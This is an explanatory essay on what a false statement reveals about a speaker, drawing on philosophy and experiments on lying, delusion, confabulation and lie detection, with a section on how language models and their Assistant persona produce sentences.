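# Inferring lies, delusion and bias from false statements, in people and in AI systems

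## What can a false statement reveal about the speaker?

People who notice that a statement is false usually explain it by something about the speaker. They may decide that she was mistaken, lied, is delusional, or has a stake in the matter. Their choice of explanation can have serious consequences. Under US federal law, for instance, a false statement to the government is a crime only if the speaker makes it "knowingly and willfully", and the wording of the statement does not settle whether she did. People now use the same vocabulary for chatbots, which also produce fluent falsehoods, but whether it fits them is disputed.

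Suppose a driver pulls in at a filling station and asks a woman there about the bridge over the river. "The bridge is open," she says. It is closed. The driver could ask four questions about her statement:

1. Is it true?
2. Does she believe it?
3. Does she have good grounds for it?
4. What is she trying to do by saying it?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner believes his comrade is hiding with cousins. To mislead his guards, he tells them the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. A speaker can also try to deceive without lying. The woman does this if she truthfully says "I drove over it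 this morning" and hopes the driver will conclude that he can do the same.

### One sentence, seven explanations

A woman who says a closed bridge is open may have crossed it an hour ago, before the barrier came down. In that case she believes what she says, has decent grounds and wants to help, so this is an honest error. If she is relying on something she half heard last week, with a closure notice on the wall behind her, she still believes it and wants to help, but most people would call her careless.

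On the traditional definition, a person lies if they make a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. The woman lies if she has seen the barrier and wants the driver to waste half an hour. She has lied even if he doesn't believe her, because the definition doesn't require her to succeed. She has not lied if she points at the flood water and says "oh yes, the bridge is open" in a tone that nobody could take seriously. *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive, and it would take surveys to find out how far ordinary speakers share the definition.

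If she owned a café on the far bank, she might knowingly distort the facts to get customers across, or her interest might keep her from ever quite asking herself why the barrier lorry was there. Motivated distortion covers both cases, the first close to lying and the second to self-deception, which makes it the least clearly defined of the labels. Its border with delusion is also unclear. Bortolotti and Mameli (2018) argue in *Self-Deception, Delusion and the Boundaries of Folk Psychology* that "motivated" delusions, like self-deception, are beliefs driven by personal interests.

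A deluded speaker usually says the sentence sincerely. The woman may be convinced that the council stages closures to keep her in town, and a photograph of the barrier may make her more certain. Clinical definitions vary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) treats resistance to counterevidence as the feature its varied examples share. It also notes that a delusion can turn out to be true, as when a man has a delusion that his wife is unfaithful and she is.

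Confabulation is also sincere. *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* defines it broadly as a false or inaccurate narrative presented as information about the world or oneself, and more narrowly as a distortion or fabrication of memory. A woman with a damaged memory might say she knows the bridge is open because she walked over it this morning, and describe the walk in detail, when her son drove her round by the motorway.

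The man at the next pump knows nothing about the bridge but likes to sound like a local. He is bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means he speaks without caring whether what he says is true.

| Label for "The bridge is open" (false) | Does the speaker believe it? | Good grounds? | What is the speaker trying to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | Often | Inform |
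| Carelessness | Yes | No, and could have checked | Inform |
| Lie | No | No | Make the listener believe it |
| Motivated distortion | Yes, no or half | Weak or one-sided | Serve an interest or loyalty, knowingly or not |
| Delusion | Yes, with conviction | No, and counterevidence has little effect | Usually inform |
| Confabulation | Yes | No, though it may seem so to the speaker | Give an account, often to fill a gap |
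| Bullshit | Does not care | Does not care | Make an impression |

The sentence is the same in every row, so the driver cannot tell from it alone which row applies. Some columns are easier to check than others. Bortolotti observes that the criteria for delusion and confabulation concern accuracy and justification, and an outsider can often investigate both by looking at the bridge and at the evidence the speaker had. A lie depends on what the speaker believes and wants, which nobody can observe directly. The columns also don't separate every pair of cases. Many ordinary people hold badly grounded beliefs and won't give them up, and *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation* concludes that such faults cannot, on their own, distinguish delusions from other beliefs.

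### Getting from the sentence to the motive

A listener can try to infer why someone made a false statement by using folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do and say by their beliefs, desires and intentions. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), this takes at least three abilities: attributing attitudes such as belief and desire, giving them contents (she believes *that the bridge is open*), and seeing how the attitudes fit together.

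A false statement alone does not show whether the speaker is mistaken or lying, because different combinations of belief and desire can produce it. Suppose a woman tells a driver that a bridge is open when it is closed. She may believe it is open and want to help him, or believe it is closed and want to mislead him. To tell which is true, the driver needs other facts, such as what she could see from where she stood, whether she gains from his detour, and which way she drives home. He can also tell her that a barrier is blocking the bridge and watch how she responds. Someone who was honestly mistaken will normally accept the correction, but a liar may also accept it and pretend to be surprised, so this test is less reliable than it seems.

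People draw such inferences all the time, in court and in daily life. Malle and Nelson (2003) consider the tendency as natural as speaking a language. People also agree on a central judgement, whether somebody did something on purpose. Chandrashekar's *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* reports two replications, with 46 and 817 participants, of a 1997 experiment by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe. Raters agreed closely, and there was no evidence that giving them a definition of intentionality changed their ratings. Participants who took the actor's perspective gave higher ratings on average than those who took an observer's. These results are good evidence that people share a concept of intentionality, but not that they apply it correctly to a stranger, since raters can all agree and be wrong.

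Philosophers also disagree about what we commit ourselves to when we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. On a "heavy-duty" reading, beliefs and desires are real inner states that cause behaviour. "Light-duty" readings make no such claim, or reject it. The best known is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. On this view, beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. The choice of reading makes little practical difference for the woman at the filling station, because the driver would make the same predictions either way. It could make a large difference for a speaker whose internal workings are nothing like a person's.

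### Two senses of "intentional"

In everyday English, an intentional act is one that somebody does on purpose. Philosophers also use "intentional" for anything that is *about* something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sums up this second sense as "aboutness", which a thought about a piano has because it is directed at a piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the two senses. Intending to do something is only one kind of intentional state, and beliefs, hopes, love and hatred are others because they are also about things. The woman's belief about the bridge is therefore an intentional state, even though she never set out to acquire it.

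Sentences and pictures have content too, at least when people use them to convey their thoughts. A road sign that still reads "Bridge open" after the bridge has closed is about the bridge and is wrong, but no one supposes that the sign meant to mislead.

To be in error, something only has to represent the world as being a certain way, so that it can be right or wrong. The sign does this, but the labels in the table require more.

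- An honest error needs a speaker who believes the statement, and carelessness adds a check that she could have made.
- A delusion needs a belief as well, or something close to one. Some philosophers have argued that delusions are nearer to imaginings, and Eric Schwitzgebel places them in between, since they fit only part of the usual profile of a belief.
- Confabulation needs sincerity, so the speaker must at least take her account to be true.
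- Motivated distortion needs an interest or a loyalty that could pull the statement one way.
- Bullshit can do without any belief about the bridge, but the man at the pump still wants something, namely to impress.
- A lie needs both a belief that the statement is false and an aim concerning what the listener will believe.

Stating something may itself require a belief and an intention, even when the statement isn't a lie. Under a common definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, the speaker must have a belief about what the words standardly express and intend the hearer to recognise that use.

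### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which engineers train to predict text made up of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, which gives the probability of each possible next token after the tokens so far. After "The bridge is", a network might give "open" a probability of 0.4 and "closed" 0.2 (invented figures), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the sentence is complete. In pre-training, the first phase of training, engineers adjust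 the network only to reduce its errors in predicting a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. Knowing common phrases is not always enough to predict this text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network needs some grasp of how multiplication works to continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?"

After pre-training, the network continues documents of any kind. To make it answer questions, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the network generates the Assistant's lines. They then post-train the network on such dialogues to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and inaccurate or harmful ones less probable. When somebody types "Is the bridge open?", the software puts the question in the user's turn and samples the Assistant's turn one token at a time. Many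 current systems first generate some reasoning or fetch a web page, and the later tokens depend on that text too.

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an example. The chatbot agrees to "think of an object", answers yes or no to each question, and finally names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. It never picked one at the start, though a system that kept hidden notes could write one down there. Similarly, a driver who gets "open" from a chatbot might get "closed" on a second try, and it is not obvious which reply, if either, would show what the system believed.

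It is also unclear who the speaker is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with characters in a novel. Shanahan and colleagues instead describe a simulator that maintains a range of possible characters and never commits to one, but they were writing in 2023 about networks before post-training. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained networks differ sharply from ones that have only been through pre-training, because post-training installs a default Assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined the internal features of a Gemma model, one of Google's openly available networks. Much of the pattern associated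 with the Assistant remained when the model played any of four other personas, but the part that remained was missing when the model wrote a story. So the Assistant seems to be a fairly stable default, though the same network can also write without it. Neither finding settles whether the network or the character believes anything.

A false sentence has more possible explanations when its author is distinct from the character who says it. Marks and colleagues imagine a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong. Or the author may be unable to write the character any better, perhaps because he believes the claim himself. Or the number may be part of a coded message to readers and have nothing to do with portraying the character. The Assistant's line "The bridge is open" has the same range of explanations. The network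 may contain the correct information and still produce a character who gets it wrong. Or its training text may predate the closure. Or the line may have a source unrelated to portraying the Assistant. The driver at the filling station had only one person's beliefs to consider, but anyone who asks whether a chatbot believes what it says has to specify whether they mean the network or the Assistant.

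## What do people count as a lie?

Philosophers based the traditional definition of lying mostly on their own intuitions. Experiments can show whether other people use the word the same way.

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay ran an early one in 1981. They proposed that a typical lie has three elements:

1. The statement is false.
2. The speaker believes it is false.
3. The speaker intends to deceive the listener.

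A story can have or lack each of the three elements, which gives eight combinations. Coleman and Kay wrote a story for each and asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether the speaker had lied. To rank the elements, they compared stories that differed in exactly two of them. For example, if people rate a true statement meant to deceive as more of a lie than a false statement not meant to deceive, intention seems to count for more than actual falsity. In the comparisons, believed falsity consistently mattered most, followed by intended deception and then actual falsity, according to a passage from their paper quoted in hellog (2016), a blog on the history of English.

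In one of the stories, Katerina hasn't studied for her arithmetic test and tells her mother "I'm sick". Her mother takes her temperature, and Katerina turns out to have measles. Her statement was true, but she believed it was false and meant to deceive. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) reports that 70% of participants judged such a speaker to be lying.

Coleman and Kay concluded that people judge whether something is a lie by comparing it with a prototype, a mental picture of the typical lie, rather than by checking it against a list of necessary conditions. The more elements it shares with the prototype, the more of a lie it is. "Bird" seems to work the same way, since most people's idea of a bird includes flying but they still count penguins. Replying to Coleman and Kay in *The definition of lie*, Sweetser (2012) traced the word's meaning to people's models of how information normally passes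 between them. If those models vary between cultures, the word's meaning might too. Studies of Arabic and Spanish speakers gave results like Coleman and Kay's, but Peeters (2018), in *(White) Lies and (Pieux) Mensonges*, rejects the idea that lying is a universal category. He notes that even Bislama, a Melanesian creole based on English, has no strict equivalent of the verb "lie".

### Can a true statement be a lie?

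Falsity, the lowest-ranked of Coleman and Kay's three elements, has caused the longest argument. In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri (2015) thought the 1981 study was too weak to settle whether a lie must be false. Its stories differed in more than the three elements, its participants knew what the study was about, and it did not control for people's tendency to agree with the experimenter.

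The study used a new story similar to Sartre's tale of the prisoner and the cemetery. Federal agents are looking for Mary, and they ask her friend Jacob where she is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so to mislead them he says she is at the grocery store, which is where she actually is. Some participants were asked whether Jacob lied, and others whether he told the truth. The form of the question made no difference. Overall, 78% answered that he lied or did not tell the truth. Only 8% did so in a version where Jacob honestly reported his mistaken belief.

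Turri and Turri had two reasons to doubt this apparently clear support for the view that only the speaker's belief matters. Participants might have answered from the point of view of Jacob, who thinks he is lying. Or they might have wanted to blame him, and "yes, he lied" was the only answer that let them. So in a second experiment, with 167 new people, they offered four answers: Jacob tried to tell the truth or tried to tell a lie, and either succeeded or failed. When his dishonest statement was true, 88% said he tried to lie and failed, and only 5% said he tried to lie and succeeded. In a third experiment, 80 people chose between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied". When the statement was false, 90% said he actually lied, compared with 10% when it was true.

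Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann (2016) replied in *Lying despite telling the truth* that the new answers had changed the question. If lying only requires saying something you believe to be false, it is hard to see how Jacob could try to lie and fail. Participants who think of lying this way have to interpret that answer differently, and the obvious interpretation is that Jacob tried to say something false and failed. To rule out this reading, Wiegmann and colleagues reran both experiments with answers that mentioned that his statement was true. Participants could now say that Jacob succeeded in telling a lie "although what he said turned out to be true", or that he failed "because" it did. Large majorities again said that he lied.

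Turri and Turri (2021), in *Lying, Fast and Slow*, reported five more experiments. In one, participants had to judge as quickly as they could. In another, they had to think for at least thirty seconds and expected to have to justify their answer. A third used a story about Karen, who tells her neighbour that her children did not swim in his pool. She thinks they did, but in fact they did not. Participants chose between "Karen thinks she lied and did actually lie" and "Karen thinks she lied but did not actually lie".

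| Experiment | Form of the answer | Called the true statement a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Turri and Turri (2015), first | Yes or no | 78% |
| The same, second | Tried to tell a lie, and succeeded or failed | 5% |
| The same, third | Tried to lie, and did or only thinks he did | 10% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues, reworking the second | As above, with the statement's truth mentioned | 72% |
| The same, reworking the third | As above, with the statement's truth mentioned | 81% |
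| Turri and Turri (2021), quick judgement | Lie or no lie | 59% |
| The same, slow judgement | Yes or no | 58% |
| The same, Karen | Thinks she lied, and did or did not | 26% |

The stories barely change from row to row, so most of the difference in the numbers must come from the answers people could choose from. Another possible explanation is that people use the noun and the verb differently. "A lie" can mean the sentence somebody told, and "lying" the act of telling it, so a person might say that Jacob was lying although what he said was not a lie. The figures give this little support. The third experiment of 2015 used the verb and the second used the noun, yet both produced very low numbers. The first experiment also used the verb, but produced 78%. Turri and Turri grant that their results do not rule out several senses of "lie", some of which require falsity. If there are several senses,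 they do not correspond neatly to the noun and the verb.

The plain yes-or-no questions are probably the best guide, because both sets of elaborate answers assume a theory of lying. "Only thinks he lied" makes sense mainly to someone who already believes that whether Jacob lied can depend on facts outside his mind. The reworked answers have a milder version of this problem, since they ask participants to endorse a reason as well as a verdict. On the plain questions, most people, but far from all, call a true but dishonest statement a lie. In the quick and slow experiments of 2021, the share who called a dishonest statement a lie was just under 60% when the statement was true, compared with 90% and 94% when it was false. People also took about a fifth of a second longer to call a true statement a lie than a false one.

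That pattern is what we would expect if people's concept of a lie were a prototype. Turri and Turri (2021) thought this was the best-supported reading, with falsity as a central element of the typical lie. This is much weaker than their 2015 claim that a lie must be false, though Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues (2021) still call falsity "essential to lying".

Turri and Turri also use the way we reason about lies to argue that a lie must be false. A man accused of lying seems to clear himself completely if he shows that what he said was true. And if we hear that an audience believed a lie about Smith's whereabouts, we conclude that the audience is wrong about where Smith is. But both inferences would be sensible even if a few lies were true, because most lies are false and the truth of a statement is usually good evidence that the speaker believed it. The man's defence would be much less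 convincing if his accuser produced a diary entry in which the man had written the opposite.

If truth does rule out lying, we need another word for what Jacob did. Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, suggests that such statements could count as "insincerities", which are dishonest without being lies. The choice of word has some practical effect, because a lie detector can at best register something about the speaker's mind or body. No reading from Jacob's body will show where Mary is, so Turri and Turri propose calling these machines dishonesty detectors.

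True statements can also mislead by what they suggest, as when the woman at the filling station says "I drove over it this morning". *How the truth can make a great lie* reports three experiments on such cases. The findings suggest that people's concept of lying depends more on what a speaker implies than on what she says. In ordinary usage, then, misleading someone with a true statement can count as lying.

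### Lies that deceive nobody

Bald-faced lies, which the speaker makes no attempt to disguise, are a hard case for the third of Coleman and Kay's elements, the intention to deceive. Krstić (2021) uses the example of a gambler who tells his wife that he wasn't gambling when she has just caught him with the betting tickets. In the standard case, the speaker believes it is common knowledge that his statement is false, meaning that he and the listener both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. So it seems that he can't be trying to deceive the listener. If he is nevertheless lying, lying does not require an intention to deceive.

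In *Don't be deceived*, Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) discuss several cases with more at stake. In one, a dean has caught a student cheating, but the student says "I didn't cheat" because she knows that the dean fears lawsuits and so never punishes anyone who does not confess. In another, a frightened witness, Frankie, tells a court that the defendant is not guilty, though everyone present knows that Frankie knows otherwise.

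One way to defend the intention condition is to deny that these people lie. The philosopher Jessica Keiser argues that Frankie doesn't lie because he doesn't assert anything. On her account, an assertion is a move in a conversation, meant to give the listener a reason to think the speaker believes what he says. She argues that Frankie has no such aim and is making a move in a different game, the courtroom game, where certain words have certain effects whether or not anybody believes them. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska object that perjury law punishes false assertions under oath, so if Frankie asserts nothing, it is unclear how he could commit perjury. They also doubt that anyone can separate conversations from other games, because many ordinary exchanges, such as buying a ticket, follow a script. And Keiser's account doesn't explain why Frankie seems to be lying.

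Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska propose that Frankie does mean to deceive the court, though not the people in the room. He wants the court to accept his statement and put it on the record, even though he can't hope to convince the individual judges. The student likewise wants the university to treat her as innocent, whatever the dean privately thinks. This fits the institutional cases well, but it assumes that an institution can be deceived while everyone who acts for it knows the truth. It doesn't explain the gambler at home, who has no institution to deceive. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska treat cases like his as irrational attempts to deceive, in which the speaker briefly believes, against all the evidence, that he might get away with it. Some of them surely are, but a husband could say the same thing out of defiance, with no such hope, and many people would probably still call that a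 lie.

Surveys partly support the second reply. In a study by the linguist Jörg Meibauer, participants judged all the bald-faced statements to be both lies and deceptive, so people do not seem to regard these cases as lies without deception. But participants may have overlooked that nobody could be fooled. They may assume, for example, that a student who denies cheating is trying to fool somebody, even when the story makes clear that this is impossible. Other evidence on whether lying requires an intent to deceive is mixed. Turri and Turri cite several studies in which both children and adults treated deceptive intent as necessary for lying, whereas Chernak and colleagues cite recent results that provide some initial evidence against this.

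### False claims and unfounded claims

A speaker can be at fault for making a statement without lying, as the careless woman at the filling station is. Philosophers discuss such cases in debates about norms of assertion, the rules for when it is proper to claim something. On the strictest of the main accounts, a person should assert only what she knows. Others require only that the claim is true, that she believes it for good reasons, or that she believes it at all. The last of these rules amounts to "don't lie".

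In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) tested which of these rules ordinary people apply, with 1,091 participants answering in their own languages. In the first study, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car. Half of the participants read that she still does, and the other half that she has switched to a German car without Bob's knowledge. Participants then judged whether Bob should say that Jill drives an American car if somebody asks. Even when this was false, 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese said he should.

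In the second study, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. In one version he has found the flight on the departure list, and in the other he has only a hunch. When he had seen the list, at least 96% of participants in each country found his claim appropriate. When he had only a hunch, 12% did in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan. In both versions, most participants agreed that Carlos believed what he said, so those who objected to the hunch were not objecting to a lie.

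Kneer concludes that people object less to false claims than to unjustified ones, which show a certain disregard for truth. The contrast between the two studies is large enough to support this. He also says that false beliefs held for good reasons are "nearly as assertible as true beliefs", which is a little too strong, because truth did make a difference in the first study. In Germany, every participant approved of Bob's claim when it was true, but three quarters did when it was false. Kneer also asked what Bob *should say* given his evidence, and people might be less forgiving of a false claim once they have acted on it and missed a flight.

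So a listener who notices a falsehood needs to know what grounds the speaker had for saying it before complaining about the speaker. She can learn little about those grounds from the falsehood itself.

### When the motive changes the verdict on truth

All these experiments assume that participants can judge whether a statement is true before they consider the speaker's mind. Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues (2023), in *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true*, found that what people think the speaker intended can affect whether they call the statement true.

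Their main experiment gave 509 Americans 24 short scenarios. In one, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally and reports that 500 did. Some participants read that the journalist was trying to inform the public accurately, and others that he was trying to inflate the politician's popularity. All the participants knew the real figure, but they were much more likely to call the report true if the journalist meant to inform. Across the scenarios, the odds of answering "true" were about 13 times as high. An increase of that size would raise the share of people calling a report true from 50% to about 93%.

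In other versions of the experiment, the journalist reported 499, which is slightly closer to 463 than 500 is. The odds of people calling the report true were about 3.6 times as high for 500 as for 499, presumably because they took 500 as an approximation and 499 as a failed attempt at an exact count. Handley-Miner and colleagues are more cautious about this result because three of their smaller preliminary studies did not find it.

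In an earlier study of theirs, participants read slanted news reports about real scientific findings and could read the findings too. Both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to call a report false the more they thought the outlet was trying to mislead. This is only a correlation, so it doesn't show whether suspicion of the outlet led to the verdict or the other way round. The rally experiment is better evidence of which caused which because the experimenters set the motive.

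Handley-Miner and colleagues suggest that a source's motive matters even to people who already know the numbers because people also use "true" and "false" to tell others whether a source is reliable. Calling the dishonest journalist's figure false would warn others about the journalist. They have not tested this explanation. They also expect the effect only when a claim is neither exactly right nor wildly wrong, so good intentions would not lead people to call 5,000 a true report of 463. Each participant saw both honest and dishonest sources, and the contrast may have enlarged the effect.

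Within that grey area, two people can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about whether a statement is false, because they have different opinions of the speaker. Inferring "she meant to mislead us" from "what she said is false" is then partly circular, since suspicion of her contributed to the judgment that her statement was false.

### How children learn to tell a lie from a mistake

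Children have to learn both that what people say can be false and that a false statement is not always a lie. They seem to learn the first surprisingly late. Three-year-olds will follow an informant who keeps misleading them for up to ten trials in a row, and when they repeat a false statement from memory, they tend to change it into a true one. Yet much younger children notice wrong labels. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, cite a 21-month-old who pointed at a cup of milk, called it beer, laughed, and added "Beer no!"

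Mascaro and Morin considered three explanations. Young children might not grasp what falsity is, and treat false statements as merely unhelpful. They might understand falsity but not realise that beliefs and assertions can be false. Or they might understand both but trust people too much to use what they know.

To decide between these, they ran six studies with 140 children in France, most of which used a game in which a coin is in one of two boxes. When the experimenter told thirteen two-year-olds "The coin is not in the red box", eleven chose the other box. In the next task, a puppet said that the coin was in a certain box, and the experimenter said that this was not true. Ten of the thirteen chose the puppet's box anyway. Two-year-olds could evidently use "not", but had trouble with "not true", perhaps because they did not yet understand the word "true". When three-year-olds were told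 that an assertion or a belief was not true, they could treat it as false. Four-year-olds could even work out where the coin was from "It is not true that it is not true that…".

The results count against the first two explanations, at least from the age of three, and Mascaro and Morin favour the third. It makes sense for a small child to be trusting, because she knows little and depends on a few adults for nearly everything. But the studies directly tested only what children understand about falsity. The idea that trust holds them back elsewhere is an inference from what they could do in these studies. The sample of two-year-olds was also very small.

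Children take time to learn to distinguish a lie from a mistake. Jean Piaget reported in the 1930s that children of about six often called an honest mistake a lie because it wasn't true. In 1984 Heinz Wimmer, Silvia Gruber and Josef Perner found that many children of four to six said a misinformed speaker had lied, even though they understood that he meant to tell the truth and were willing to reward him for it.

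In 1990, Strichartz and Burton acted out short puppet plays for children and adults and found that the meaning of "lie" changes with age. Preschoolers and first graders went by whether the statement was true. Fifth graders had begun to consider what the speaker believed, but were less willing than adults to let that override the facts. Turri and Turri cite this study as strong evidence that falsity is central to lying, because truth affected people's answers more than any other element of the plays. But that effect came mainly from the youngest children. About 70% of the adults said that a puppet was lying when it said something true that it believed to be false.

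## Why do people read a motive into someone else's error?

Suppose the driver reaches the river, finds a barrier across the road and thinks back to the woman at the filling station. "She lives round here," he tells himself. "She must have known." Then he starts to wonder what she had to gain by sending him the wrong way. His reasoning has three steps:

1. What she said is false.
2. She has the same facts as I do, so she knew it was false.
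3. Something other than the facts must explain why she said it, such as a motive or a defect in her thinking.

He is looking at the barrier, so he can be sure her statement was false. But he has hardly any evidence about what she knew. If she hadn't heard about the closure, there is no motive to look for.

### Belief as the default

People don't usually look for motives, because they believe most of what they hear. Timothy Levine (2014), a communication researcher, made this the starting point of truth-default theory. According to the theory, listeners presume that a speaker is honest and don't consider otherwise until something makes them suspicious.

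Levine's favourite example, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), is the confederate, an assistant who poses as an ordinary participant in a psychology experiment. Researchers often use confederates, and the real participants almost never suspect them. People notice some lies when a researcher asks them to judge who is lying, but the question itself makes them suspicious. Even then, they judge only about 54% of statements correctly on average, and they do better on truths than on lies because they tend to call statements honest.

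In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine traces the idea to an experiment that he and Steve McCornack published in 1990. They made some participants suspicious by warning them about possible lies, but even the most suspicious group leaned towards belief. Suspicion does not seem to improve people's judgement overall, because suspicious listeners catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Similarly, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* (2025) cites a replication in which trusting people believed more statements but were no better or worse at telling truths from lies.

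Levine first thought of the tendency to believe what others say as lazy thinking, but he came to see it as useful. Most people are honest most of the time, so a listener who believes everybody will usually be right. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for IAI, he also argues that checking every statement would be an unthinkable burden.

If people believe others by default, something has to make them suspect a lie. Levine's triggers include a shifty manner, a warning from a third person, a statement the listener already knows to be false, and a motive to lie. A shifty manner is a much poorer guide than evidence, since some liars are smooth and some honest people are awkward. According to Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection*, people discover most everyday lies after the fact, through a confession or evidence that the statement was false. The driver discovers the falsehood when he sees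 the barrier, but people presumably discover most honest errors through such evidence too.

### Where the motive comes from

Levine and his colleagues think listeners often decide whether to believe someone by asking whether a person in the speaker's position would have a reason to lie. They call this the projected-motive model. It implies that people tend to believe confessions, including false ones, because it is hard to see why anyone would tell a lie that would get them into trouble. Levine, Kim and Blair first tested the model in 2010 on confessions and denials, and *What's New with Tim* (2025) mentions two later field studies of art-forgery scandals in Korea.

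In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) tested how much a motive to lie matters when people don't know whether a statement is true. They showed 300 people, nearly all students, a statement by a Ms K., who says that a coworker tried to assault her. Some participants first read that the coworker had won a promotion instead of her, and that she had stormed out of his office two days before the alleged assault. Others read that the two had always got on well, or read nothing about their relationship. The statement came in three versions. One contained many features typical of real memories, such as feelings, odd details and spontaneous corrections, and the other two contained fewer.

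When participants had no reason to suspect a motive, at least 82% judged the statement true, whichever version they read. Hearing about a possible motive made little difference for the richest version, but it reduced the share from about 80% to about 50% for the other two. Participants in every group noticed that some versions were richer than others, but they used this to judge whether Ms K. was telling the truth only when they had heard about a possible motive.

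This fits truth-default theory well. The motive made people examine the statement instead of simply rejecting it. That is a fairly sensible use of a motive, although it would disadvantage a real victim who had quarrelled with her attacker and remembered few details.

Listeners may also project their own motives onto the speaker. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (2024) describes an experiment with 100 people in which other players lied about a quarter of the time. Participants lied more when £5 was at stake than when a penny was. They also became more suspicious of the other players, perhaps because they thought the others had more to gain too. That would have been a reasonable guess, but it was wrong, because the other players lied no more often than before.

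### How much a motive should count

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a motive should affect the driver's judgment and how much that judgment depends on his assumption that the woman knew. All the numbers below are invented.

Imagine that drivers ask 1,000 local people about the closed bridge, and that none of the locals has a reason to mislead them. Suppose 10% of the locals mistakenly believe the bridge is open, and 90% of that group say so, which gives 90 honest errors. The other 900 people know the bridge is closed, but 2% of them say it is open anyway, which gives 18 lies. So 108 people make the false statement, and 18 of them, or about 17%, are lying.

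Now suppose everybody has a motive to lie, such as a share in the café on the far bank, and 30% of the people who know the truth therefore lie. There are still 90 honest errors but now 270 lies, so the probability that someone who makes the false statement is lying rises to 75%.

Finally, suppose again that nobody has a motive, but that the closure is so obvious that only 1% of people could be mistaken about it. Only 9 people make an honest error and about 20 lie, so the probability of a lie is about 69% even without a motive.

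In general, if $m$ is the probability that a speaker is mistaken and $k$ is the probability that a speaker who knows the truth will make the false statement, then

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{false statement}) = \frac{(1-m)\,k}{(1-m)\,k + 0.9\,m}$$

| Situation | Mistaken ($m$) | Say it although they know better ($k$) | Probability of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Motive | 10% | 30% | 75% |
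| Obvious fact, no motive | 1% | 2% | 69% |
| Obvious fact, motive | 1% | 30% | 97% |
| Little-known fact, no motive | 30% | 2% | 5% |

The assumption that the speaker knows the truth affects the driver's conclusion almost as much as the motive does. Even if the speaker has no motive to lie, a lie is the more likely explanation if the driver thinks that fewer than about 2% of people would be mistaken. His conclusion depends on this figure, and he probably has no idea whether it is really 1% or 10%.

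He can also make things worse by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose he decides that she must have known, concludes that she lied, and only then infers a motive, such as a dislike of tourists. If he treats this motive as further evidence that she lied, his estimate will rise from 69% towards 97% without his having learned anything new about her.

The example also shows why a motive alone is a weak reason to disbelieve someone. Among people with a share in the café, 70% of those who know about the closure still tell the truth. The 75% figure applies only to those whose statement turned out to be false. Schemmel and colleagues' participants did not know whether Ms K.'s statement was false, so a motive should have affected their judgment much less than it should affect the driver's.

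The sums count every knowing falsehood as a lie, including jokes and slips of the tongue, and leave out bullshitters, like the man at the next pump. Correcting either problem would make a lie less probable. The sums also assume that the driver is right about the bridge, which is safe enough when he is standing in front of a barrier but not when the argument is about economic policy.

This arithmetic shows where people's reasoning is vulnerable, even if they don't do it in their heads. Some psychologists think people do something like it, though. According to the "adaptive lie detector" account, a rival to truth-default theory, people judge honesty by Bayesian reasoning from whatever information they have. Levine and Street compare the two accounts in *Lie–truth judgments* and find that they make many of the same predictions about behaviour, despite proposing very different mental processes.

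### Why the speaker "must have known"

The driver's weakest assumption is that almost nobody could be mistaken about the bridge. People may make this kind of assumption because they are convinced that they see the world as it is, a conviction the psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward called naive realism.

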